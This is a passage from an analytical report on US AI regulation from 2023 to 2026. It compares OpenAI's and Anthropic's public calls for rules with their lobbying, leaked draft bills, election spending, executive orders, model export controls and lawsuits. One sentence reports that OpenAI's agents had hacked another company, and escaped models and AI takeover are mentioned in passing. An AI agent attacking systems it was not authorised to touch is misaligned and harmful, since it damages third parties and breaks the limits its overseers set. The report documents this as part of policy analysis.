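By 2026, a federal law had become a possible alternative to state rules or no rules. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, was negotiating a bill with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Stan, the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let them go to federal court if the government blocked a model. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary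 might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

The negotiators hadn't settled who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, publicly raised her own concerns on 9 September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the bill to face difficulties but still considered it the most likely way to get a law passed that year.

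OpenAI's support for the talks matched its public statements at the time. On the day Cantwell spoke out, Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation that can evolve as the technology does." Business Standard lists testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting among the company's demands. OpenAI's representatives also said they needed independent auditors if the government wouldn't regulate, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

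Still, OpenAI's support for the talks didn't commit it to any particular duty, because the senators had published no text. The talks also offered the preemption that OpenAI had wanted since 2025. A vote on a bill with government testing and a usable veto would have been a better test of its support.

Gold and Wu report that Anthropic, like Democrats and AI safety groups, worried that the talks could let the industry police itself. On its face, this was the more demanding position, since Anthropic was holding out for stronger rules than OpenAI would accept.

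The talks stalled before anyone could find out whether the companies would back a bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that they were at a standstill by 29 September. Before the August recess, Cruz had cancelled a committee session to amend and vote on a bill, because he wanted to concentrate on child safety. He now said any such session would have to wait until after the November election. In early October, Cantwell released her own framework on catastrophic risk, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. As of early December, the committee doesn't appear to have voted on a bill, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January will have to start again.

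### Anthropic's own draft

Anthropic's scepticism about the talks looked less principled once its draft bill leaked in October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the text was last edited on 29 September, about two weeks after the company's worries about self-policing became public. Yet the draft relied heavily on evaluators whom the AI companies could choose and pay.

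Those evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and, according to Bot Mutiny, report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. But they could certify themselves. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) cites a warning from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

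Hashim compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Both relied on outside evaluators, but the FRONTIER Act set standards and licensing requirements for them. An early version would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group had already complained that it did too little. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research, but much weaker overall.

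The draft's main weakness was how the government could stop a model. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which could then halt the model for 45 days. The judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety campaign group, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

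Anthropic's draft would also have overridden SB 53, which the company had endorsed a year earlier, along with the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. It would have prevented states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have tightened the rules, which made the draft worse on this point than OpenAI's slogan about regulation that evolves.

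Anthropic defended its leaked draft bill but then said it would revise parts of it. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said staff had turned the company's framework into legislative language because some congressional offices wanted to see it, and that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic would like in a law. He wanted preemption of state law to be narrow, "even scalpel-like," and promised to make clear that states could still regulate evaluators and require companies to be able to shut a model down. Stanciuc (2026) reported the planned changes on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

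Cimino also said that the draft's danger threshold ($1 billion in damage or 50 casualties) came directly from California law. That is true but a little misleading, because SB 53 uses the figures to define which dangers a company has to plan for and write about, while Anthropic's draft used them to define when the government could stop a model. A high threshold does much more harm in the draft, since officials could not act on anything below it.

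On the court process, Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Anthropic had some reason to worry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, says the government had already stopped the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, without a proper procedure and argued about it later. But he concluded that the government should have a formal power to take a dangerous model down at once, followed by a quick challenge in court, and he thought Anthropic had put its business interests first. His version would protect companies from arbitrary decisions nearly as well as Anthropic's, and would protect the public better.

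On 7 December, Amodei said he hadn't read the draft, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that the preemption language was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He also said Anthropic's position on regulation hadn't changed, and promised to lobby in person from then on. This is hard to reconcile with the company's October statement that the draft represented its framework. If Amodei is right, the company's lobbyists were offering Congress weaker terms than its chief executive wanted, and legislators who received the draft would have had no way of knowing that.

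### Lobbying and election money

Both companies have spent far more on federal lobbying since their leaders first testified. The totals come from the disclosures that lobbyists file with Congress:

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | About $3 million | About $3 million |

These figures don't show whether a company lobbied for or against a rule, and they exclude lobbying in state capitals and Brussels, where much of the argument took place. The total for 2026 won't be available until January, when the companies report on the fourth quarter.

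Election spending is much larger, and its aim is clearer. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support politicians who favour light national rules over state ones. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in gifts and pledges by the end of the year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025. The other main backer is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI.

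That money came from Brockman, not OpenAI. Executives can hold political views that their companies don't share, and the fund's other supporters include Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic. But Brockman's $25 million is about eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying that year. A legislator who heard OpenAI ask for regulation could reasonably wonder whether its president's donation better reflected what the company wanted. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

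In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who want AI safeguards and opposes preemption unless Congress passes something stronger. A political committee linked to the group then spent $450,000 supporting Bores. Because the gift came from the company itself, it is better evidence of Anthropic's position than the Brockmans' gift is of OpenAI's. The gift also makes the leaked draft more awkward, because Anthropic was funding opposition to weak preemption while its lobbyists were circulating a version of weak preemption.

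Both companies' election spending was at least partly self-interested. ABC News reports that experts and former government evaluators thought both were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, at a time when they needed new capital. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been asking for regulation for several years, which the record supports.

### Do the companies' explanations hold up?

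A company can support regulation and still want it to come from Washington. Fifty sets of state rules would be wasteful, and states have less expertise in national security than the federal government. But if that was why OpenAI opposed SB 1047, it should have been pushing for a binding federal law at the time, and it wasn't. In July 2024, three weeks before Kwon's letter, OpenAI endorsed three Senate bills. One would have given the government's AI safety institute a permanent legal basis, and the others would have paid for research computing and education. None would have required OpenAI to pass a test. The company offered a voluntary partnership in 2025 and was still arguing against mandatory approvals in June 2026.

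The explanation fits better from September 2026, when OpenAI asked for mandatory rules and backed talks that included a government veto. By then, OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, and several legislators wanted harsher measures.

Anthropic can argue for federal rules more convincingly because it accepted state laws while it waited for them. Cimino says the company has held since 2024 that Congress should override states on AI safety only if it sets a very strong national standard. Anthropic's own draft did not meet that condition, and the company more or less admitted this by promising to rewrite the preemption clause.

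The other common defence is that a company agrees with a bill's aim but not its wording. A company that sincerely objects on these grounds should name the clauses it wants changed, and should become more supportive once legislators change them. Anthropic did both with SB 1047, even though most of its amendments weakened the bill. OpenAI did neither, and Kwon objected to California regulating the subject at all, so redrafting the bill could not have resolved his objection.

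The hardest test of a company's support for regulation is a bill that would make it do much more than it already does. SB 53 required little of Anthropic beyond its existing practice. SB 1047 would have exposed it to lawsuits and outside audits, and Amodei's hesitant letter to Newsom about that bill is still the best evidence from actual legislation that Anthropic would back such requirements. Amodei's five demands of November 2026 would go much further, but no legislator has yet turned them into a bill.

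### Words and positions compared

| What the leaders had asked for | Bill or proposal | Company's position | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023: licences for the most powerful models | EU AI Act | OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 against treating general-purpose models as high-risk; Altman briefly threatened to leave Europe | In force, with separate duties for general-purpose models |
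| Altman, May 2023: licences and safety tests | SB 1047 | OpenAI opposed it | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Amodei, July 2023: tests a model must pass before release | SB 1047 | Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, then gave lukewarm support | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Altman, May 2025: one light-touch federal framework | Moratorium on state laws | OpenAI had asked for preemption in March 2025 | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
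| Amodei, June 2025: a national transparency standard | Moratorium on state laws | Anthropic opposed it | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Altman, May 2025: one light-touch federal framework | SB 53 | OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with other regimes | Signed in September 2025 |
| Amodei, June 2025: a national transparency standard | SB 53 | Anthropic endorsed it | Signed in September 2025 |
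| Both companies: national rules instead of many state ones | RAISE Act | Clark criticised the strong version; both companies welcomed the weaker one | Signed in December 2025 after a rewrite |
| OpenAI, September 2026: mandatory national rules | Senate Commerce talks | OpenAI supported them | Stalled, with no committee vote |
| Amodei, September 2026: outside evaluators and limits on pace | Senate Commerce talks | Anthropic was sceptical and circulated its own, narrower draft | Stalled; Anthropic promised to revise its draft |

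## Did the warnings change what governments did?

The warnings changed what governments discussed more than what they required. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring companies to license or test frontier models. The federal government started vetting some models before release that year, roughly as Altman and Amodei had asked in 2023, but a new model's hacking ability explains this better than anyone's testimony does.

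| Request | Closest government action | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing (Altman, 2023) | Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Never became law |
| Tests a model must pass (both, 2023) | Voluntary agreements, then an executive order in June 2026 | Voluntary on paper |
| Better measurement of risks (Amodei, 2023) | US AI Safety Institute | Survives under another name |
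| Tighter chip controls (Amodei, 2023; Clark and Chhabra, 2025) | A worldwide licensing rule, January 2025 | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| An international authority (OpenAI, 2023) | UN scientific panel and dialogue | No power over companies |

### How to judge influence

A government that does what a company asked might have done it anyway. Four questions help to separate the two cases:

1. Did the request come before officials started work on the policy?
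2. Does the official text cite the speaker, or copy details that only the speaker had proposed?
3. Did other people ask for the same thing?
4. Would events have produced the policy without any request? After 2022 the obvious candidate is ChatGPT, whose popularity would have drawn legislators to AI even if Altman had stayed at home.

The first question is harder to answer than it looks, because a senator may have heard an idea from a company in private.

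### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced a plan for AI legislation on 8 September 2023, less than four months after Altman testified to them. They had questioned Altman and Amodei more closely than other senators had, so their plan is the best place to look for the influence of the two men's testimony.

AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the senators' proposal. An independent body would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The body could audit applicants. People harmed by AI could sue, and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, would not protect AI companies. The senators also wanted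 export controls on advanced models and chips, disclosure of training data, and strict limits on generative AI for children.

The idea of a new regulator was older than Altman's request for one. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary of the May hearing, Senators Bennet and Welch reintroduced a bill for a digital regulator two days after Altman testified, so they had written its first version well before. Schumer had announced in April that he was working on AI legislation.

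The text broadly matches Altman's plan, with a licensing body, tests and audits. It leaves out his most distinctive details, a capability threshold and lighter rules for models below it. It also gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that needs a licence, although Altman had meant his scheme for later models, so OpenAI would have needed a licence for a product it was already selling.

Other parts resemble what other people at the hearings wanted. Montgomery had argued for rules on high-risk uses, Marcus for disclosure of training data, and Amodei for a secure supply chain. Hawley had most favoured the right to sue. He had also complained that industries capture their regulators, which may explain a clause on conflicts of interest "to mitigate capture and revolving door concerns." In June, the executive director of CSET had told a House committee that the country might need a new organisation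 to license AI software. That was a month after Altman's hearing, so the idea may not have arisen independently, but Marcus had asked for a similar agency at the same hearing as Altman.

ChatGPT probably made some kind of framework inevitable. Blumenthal had opened the May hearing with remarks that ChatGPT wrote. Altman may have made it a little easier for senators to put licensing first. A senator who proposes licensing can normally expect the industry to object, but here the industry's best-known company had asked for it.

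Congress also never enacted the plan, though Blumenthal had hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). It faced several obstacles. Schumer, who controlled the Senate's agenda, was running his own process, and Republicans held the House. The plan combined licensing with private lawsuits and the loss of Section 230 protection, which gave nearly every technology company a reason to oppose some part of it. Then Trump took office in 2025 with a promise to remove constraints on AI, and by that May Altman himself was calling government approvals disastrous. By September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were asking their leaders for much less, a vote on a bill to test AI systems.

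### Testing from 2023 to 2025

On 21 July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and five other companies promised the White House that they would let independent experts help test their models before release. Four days later, Amodei asked the Senate to make such tests compulsory, so his testimony can't have produced the promises. The companies influenced the promises through negotiation instead. Their chief executives had discussed the same subject with Vice President Harris in May.

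President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 legally required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly a fifth of that figure, so the threshold, like Altman's licensing plan, was aimed at future models. Companies didn't need permission to release a model, however bad its test results were.

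Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The reporting rule had lasted less than 15 months.

The testing institutes lasted longer. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Britain's grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in April, three weeks before Altman's hearing, so his testimony didn't cause that either. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency Amodei had requested money for. His request came before the announcement and could have influenced it, but Bengio and Russell also wanted outside testing.

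In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes two weaknesses in the agreements, which did not make test results public and left out other frontier developers. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the center in May 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The American office for measuring what models can do has thus survived under a president who had promised to undo his predecessor's AI policy, which makes it the most durable result of the requests of 2023.

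### The order of June 2026

The second case is Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

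Altman and Amodei had been asking for government testing since 2023, three years before Trump acted in the spring of 2026. For the first 15 months of his term he had done the opposite, so something other than their request must explain why he changed course when he did.

The most likely cause is Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company announced in April was extremely good at finding security flaws and withheld from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. A legal analysis published by Mondaq names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst for the order.

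The order's wording supports this explanation. It covers hacking but omits biological weapons and loss of control, the dangers Amodei had spent the most time on. Tanner and colleagues point out that it gives the standards institute only a consultative role and doesn't directly mention testing. If officials had been working from the executives' testimony, they would probably have copied more of it. The order does resemble what Altman was asking for in Washington that month, testing without approvals, but he may have been adapting to the new policy rather than shaping it.

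There was also pressure to limit government review of AI models. The White House called off a 21 May signing ceremony for its executive order over worries about American competitiveness, and the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

So the government acted in response to a product, after testimony had failed to move it. Anthropic still had some influence, because it chose to announce what Mythos could do, hold the model back and brief officials, who could then check the claim. If it had simply put Mythos on sale, Washington would still have been alarmed, though perhaps only after the first serious attack.

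### A veto without a law

The government soon went beyond the voluntary scheme. On 10 June, Amodei published his essay asking for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Two days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, and Anthropic had to withdraw both from the public. Crilly reported in *Security expert* (2026) that the government had lifted the controls by 1 July, after Anthropic added safeguards.

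On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and it got clearance for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The center leans left and disagrees with Trump on many issues, but the free-market Cato Institute (2026) reached almost the same conclusion, calling the result "a licensing system in disguise." Cato adds that officials justified the controls with verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation.

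Altman's 2023 request had in a sense been met, though in a form nobody had asked for. Amodei's essay had called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions," but Anthropic received what the law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes as a "standardless export letter." The essay probably did not cause the letter, which came only two days later, when the administration was already in a legal fight with the company.

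A proper licensing system would need a law from Congress. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit scheme that had no basis in statute. Export controls let officials block particular models under existing law, but without the published standards and appeals that a new statute could require.

The administration finished the details of its voluntary scheme in early August and kept them secret. It still hadn't published them on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Until it does, outsiders can't compare the scheme with what the companies requested.

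### Chip controls

Anthropic has asked for limits on chip exports more consistently than for anything else, but has mostly been losing the argument since 2025. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and nine months before Amodei testified, so neither the release nor his testimony can explain the original restrictions.

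The high point came in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework. Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* describes it as a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and closed AI models. Anthropic supported the rule in April and wanted parts of it tightened. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, days before companies would have had to comply.

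Clark and Chhabra both asked Congress for tighter controls in 2025, but Trump loosened them. Six days after Chhabra testified, he announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chip, which was far better than any it could previously sell to China. Nvidia was a builder too, with a larger business at stake, and Trump listened to its chief executive.

The scandal over Nvidia's compliance with the existing rules brought new support for chip controls in late 2026. Hendrix and Jackson list export control legislation attached to the annual defence bill among the issues in dispute in November. If Congress tightens the rules, suspicion of smuggling will deserve much of the credit, more than Anthropic's testimony.

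### What the UN created

In May 2023, six days after Altman testified, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect the most advanced systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Marcus had backed a similar body at the hearing. Guterres cited warnings by AI's own creators when he addressed the Security Council that July. On the second test, this is the strongest evidence of influence in the record.

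The bodies that the UN went on to create have none of those powers. The General Assembly set up two in 2025:

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It published its first report in July 2026 and deliberately made no policy recommendations, because the co-chairs thought these would politicise its evidence.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together all 193 member states. It met in Geneva that same month and will meet again in New York in May 2027, the last session for which it has a mandate.

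Governments also had other priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank building countries' own AI capacity first, while most others put safety first. A poor country with few computers has good reason to worry more about being left out than about a rogue AI agent.

American opposition would have limited any stronger body. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control and global governance of AI (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He and Trump repeated the position in 2026, and the United States sent only a senior adviser to speak in Geneva. The UN panel estimated that the country has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, so an inspectorate would need American consent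 to examine most of it. China is meanwhile building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it.

The executives did gain a place in policy discussions. Clark joined a UN-backed commission of about 44 leaders in July 2026, alongside presidents and the heads of Nvidia and Amazon. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

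### The warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a court to block further development of frontier models under California's law against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

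The plaintiffs drew much of their opening argument from the defendants' own statements. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity, which Blumenthal had read out in the Senate, and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly. It cites a news report of the July 2023 hearing for Amodei's warning about biological attacks. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors, in its share prospectus, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," after listing the dangers that the companies describe.

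A plaintiff can generally use a defendant's own statements against it, and Altman would struggle to argue in court that his warnings were baseless while he repeats them at the UN. But the statements show only that the executives believed the risk was real. The plaintiffs still have to show that developing AI despite that risk breaks this law, and a state judge may be reluctant to halt an industry when Congress has chosen not to. The case is at an early stage.

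The lawsuit could change what executives say even if it fails. Warnings now carry legal risk because plaintiffs can quote them, so those that continue should be somewhat more believable. There may also be fewer of them, because company lawyers will prefer silence. But silence offers limited protection. The complaint also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, whose remarks about "safety concerns" were much milder than Amodei's, and Meta is still a defendant.

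### From hoax to accord

The other unwanted effect was political. On 14 September 2026, Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, named himself the "Hoax Buster" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) observes that he put the warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation and climate change. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated."

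Such language makes it harder for Republican legislators to act on the warnings, since agreeing with Amodei now means rejecting Trump's claim of a hoax. The executives had wanted a law that both parties could support. By intervening eight weeks before an election, they may have made one less likely in the short term, although several Republicans kept negotiating.

Trump's conduct was less dismissive than his posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he boasted the same day that he had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He may have believed that hacking was a real danger and an AI takeover was not, which would at least fit the June order.

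Fifteen days later, he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

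The accord's first deadline is 31 December. By then, each company will hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team, and by 31 January 2027 it will set minimum standards for its technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty.

Outside scrutiny was the first step in Amodei's September plan, so the accord looks like a partial success for him, and it easily passes the timing test. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to give evaluators access, and the government imposed no obligation beyond that promise. The accord may matter more for companies such as Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had not promised the same.

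### What the next Congress has announced

The Democrats who will lead committees from January have been blunt about their plans. Robert Garcia, who is due to chair the House Oversight Committee, responded to the election with the statement "Lawyer up." Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) quotes another incoming chair, whose entire statement was "Subpoenas." The law firm expects AI and data centres to feature in investigations by many committees.

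Subpoenas will take a little longer than the rhetoric suggests. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the first ones early in the year, because committees must first organise and adopt their rules. Incoming chairs can already send letters and ask companies to preserve documents. The firm also notes that subpoenas are hard to enforce and that committees usually prefer to negotiate, which gives a cooperative company some control over what it provides and when.

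Congress may investigate Nvidia before OpenAI and Anthropic. The newest entries in Hendrix and Jackson's list are almost all about Nvidia. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department, and Senator Andy Kim wants Huang and two cabinet secretaries to testify under oath. But the hearings that Casar requested in August no longer depend on Johnson, and unlike a bill, they don't need Trump's signature.
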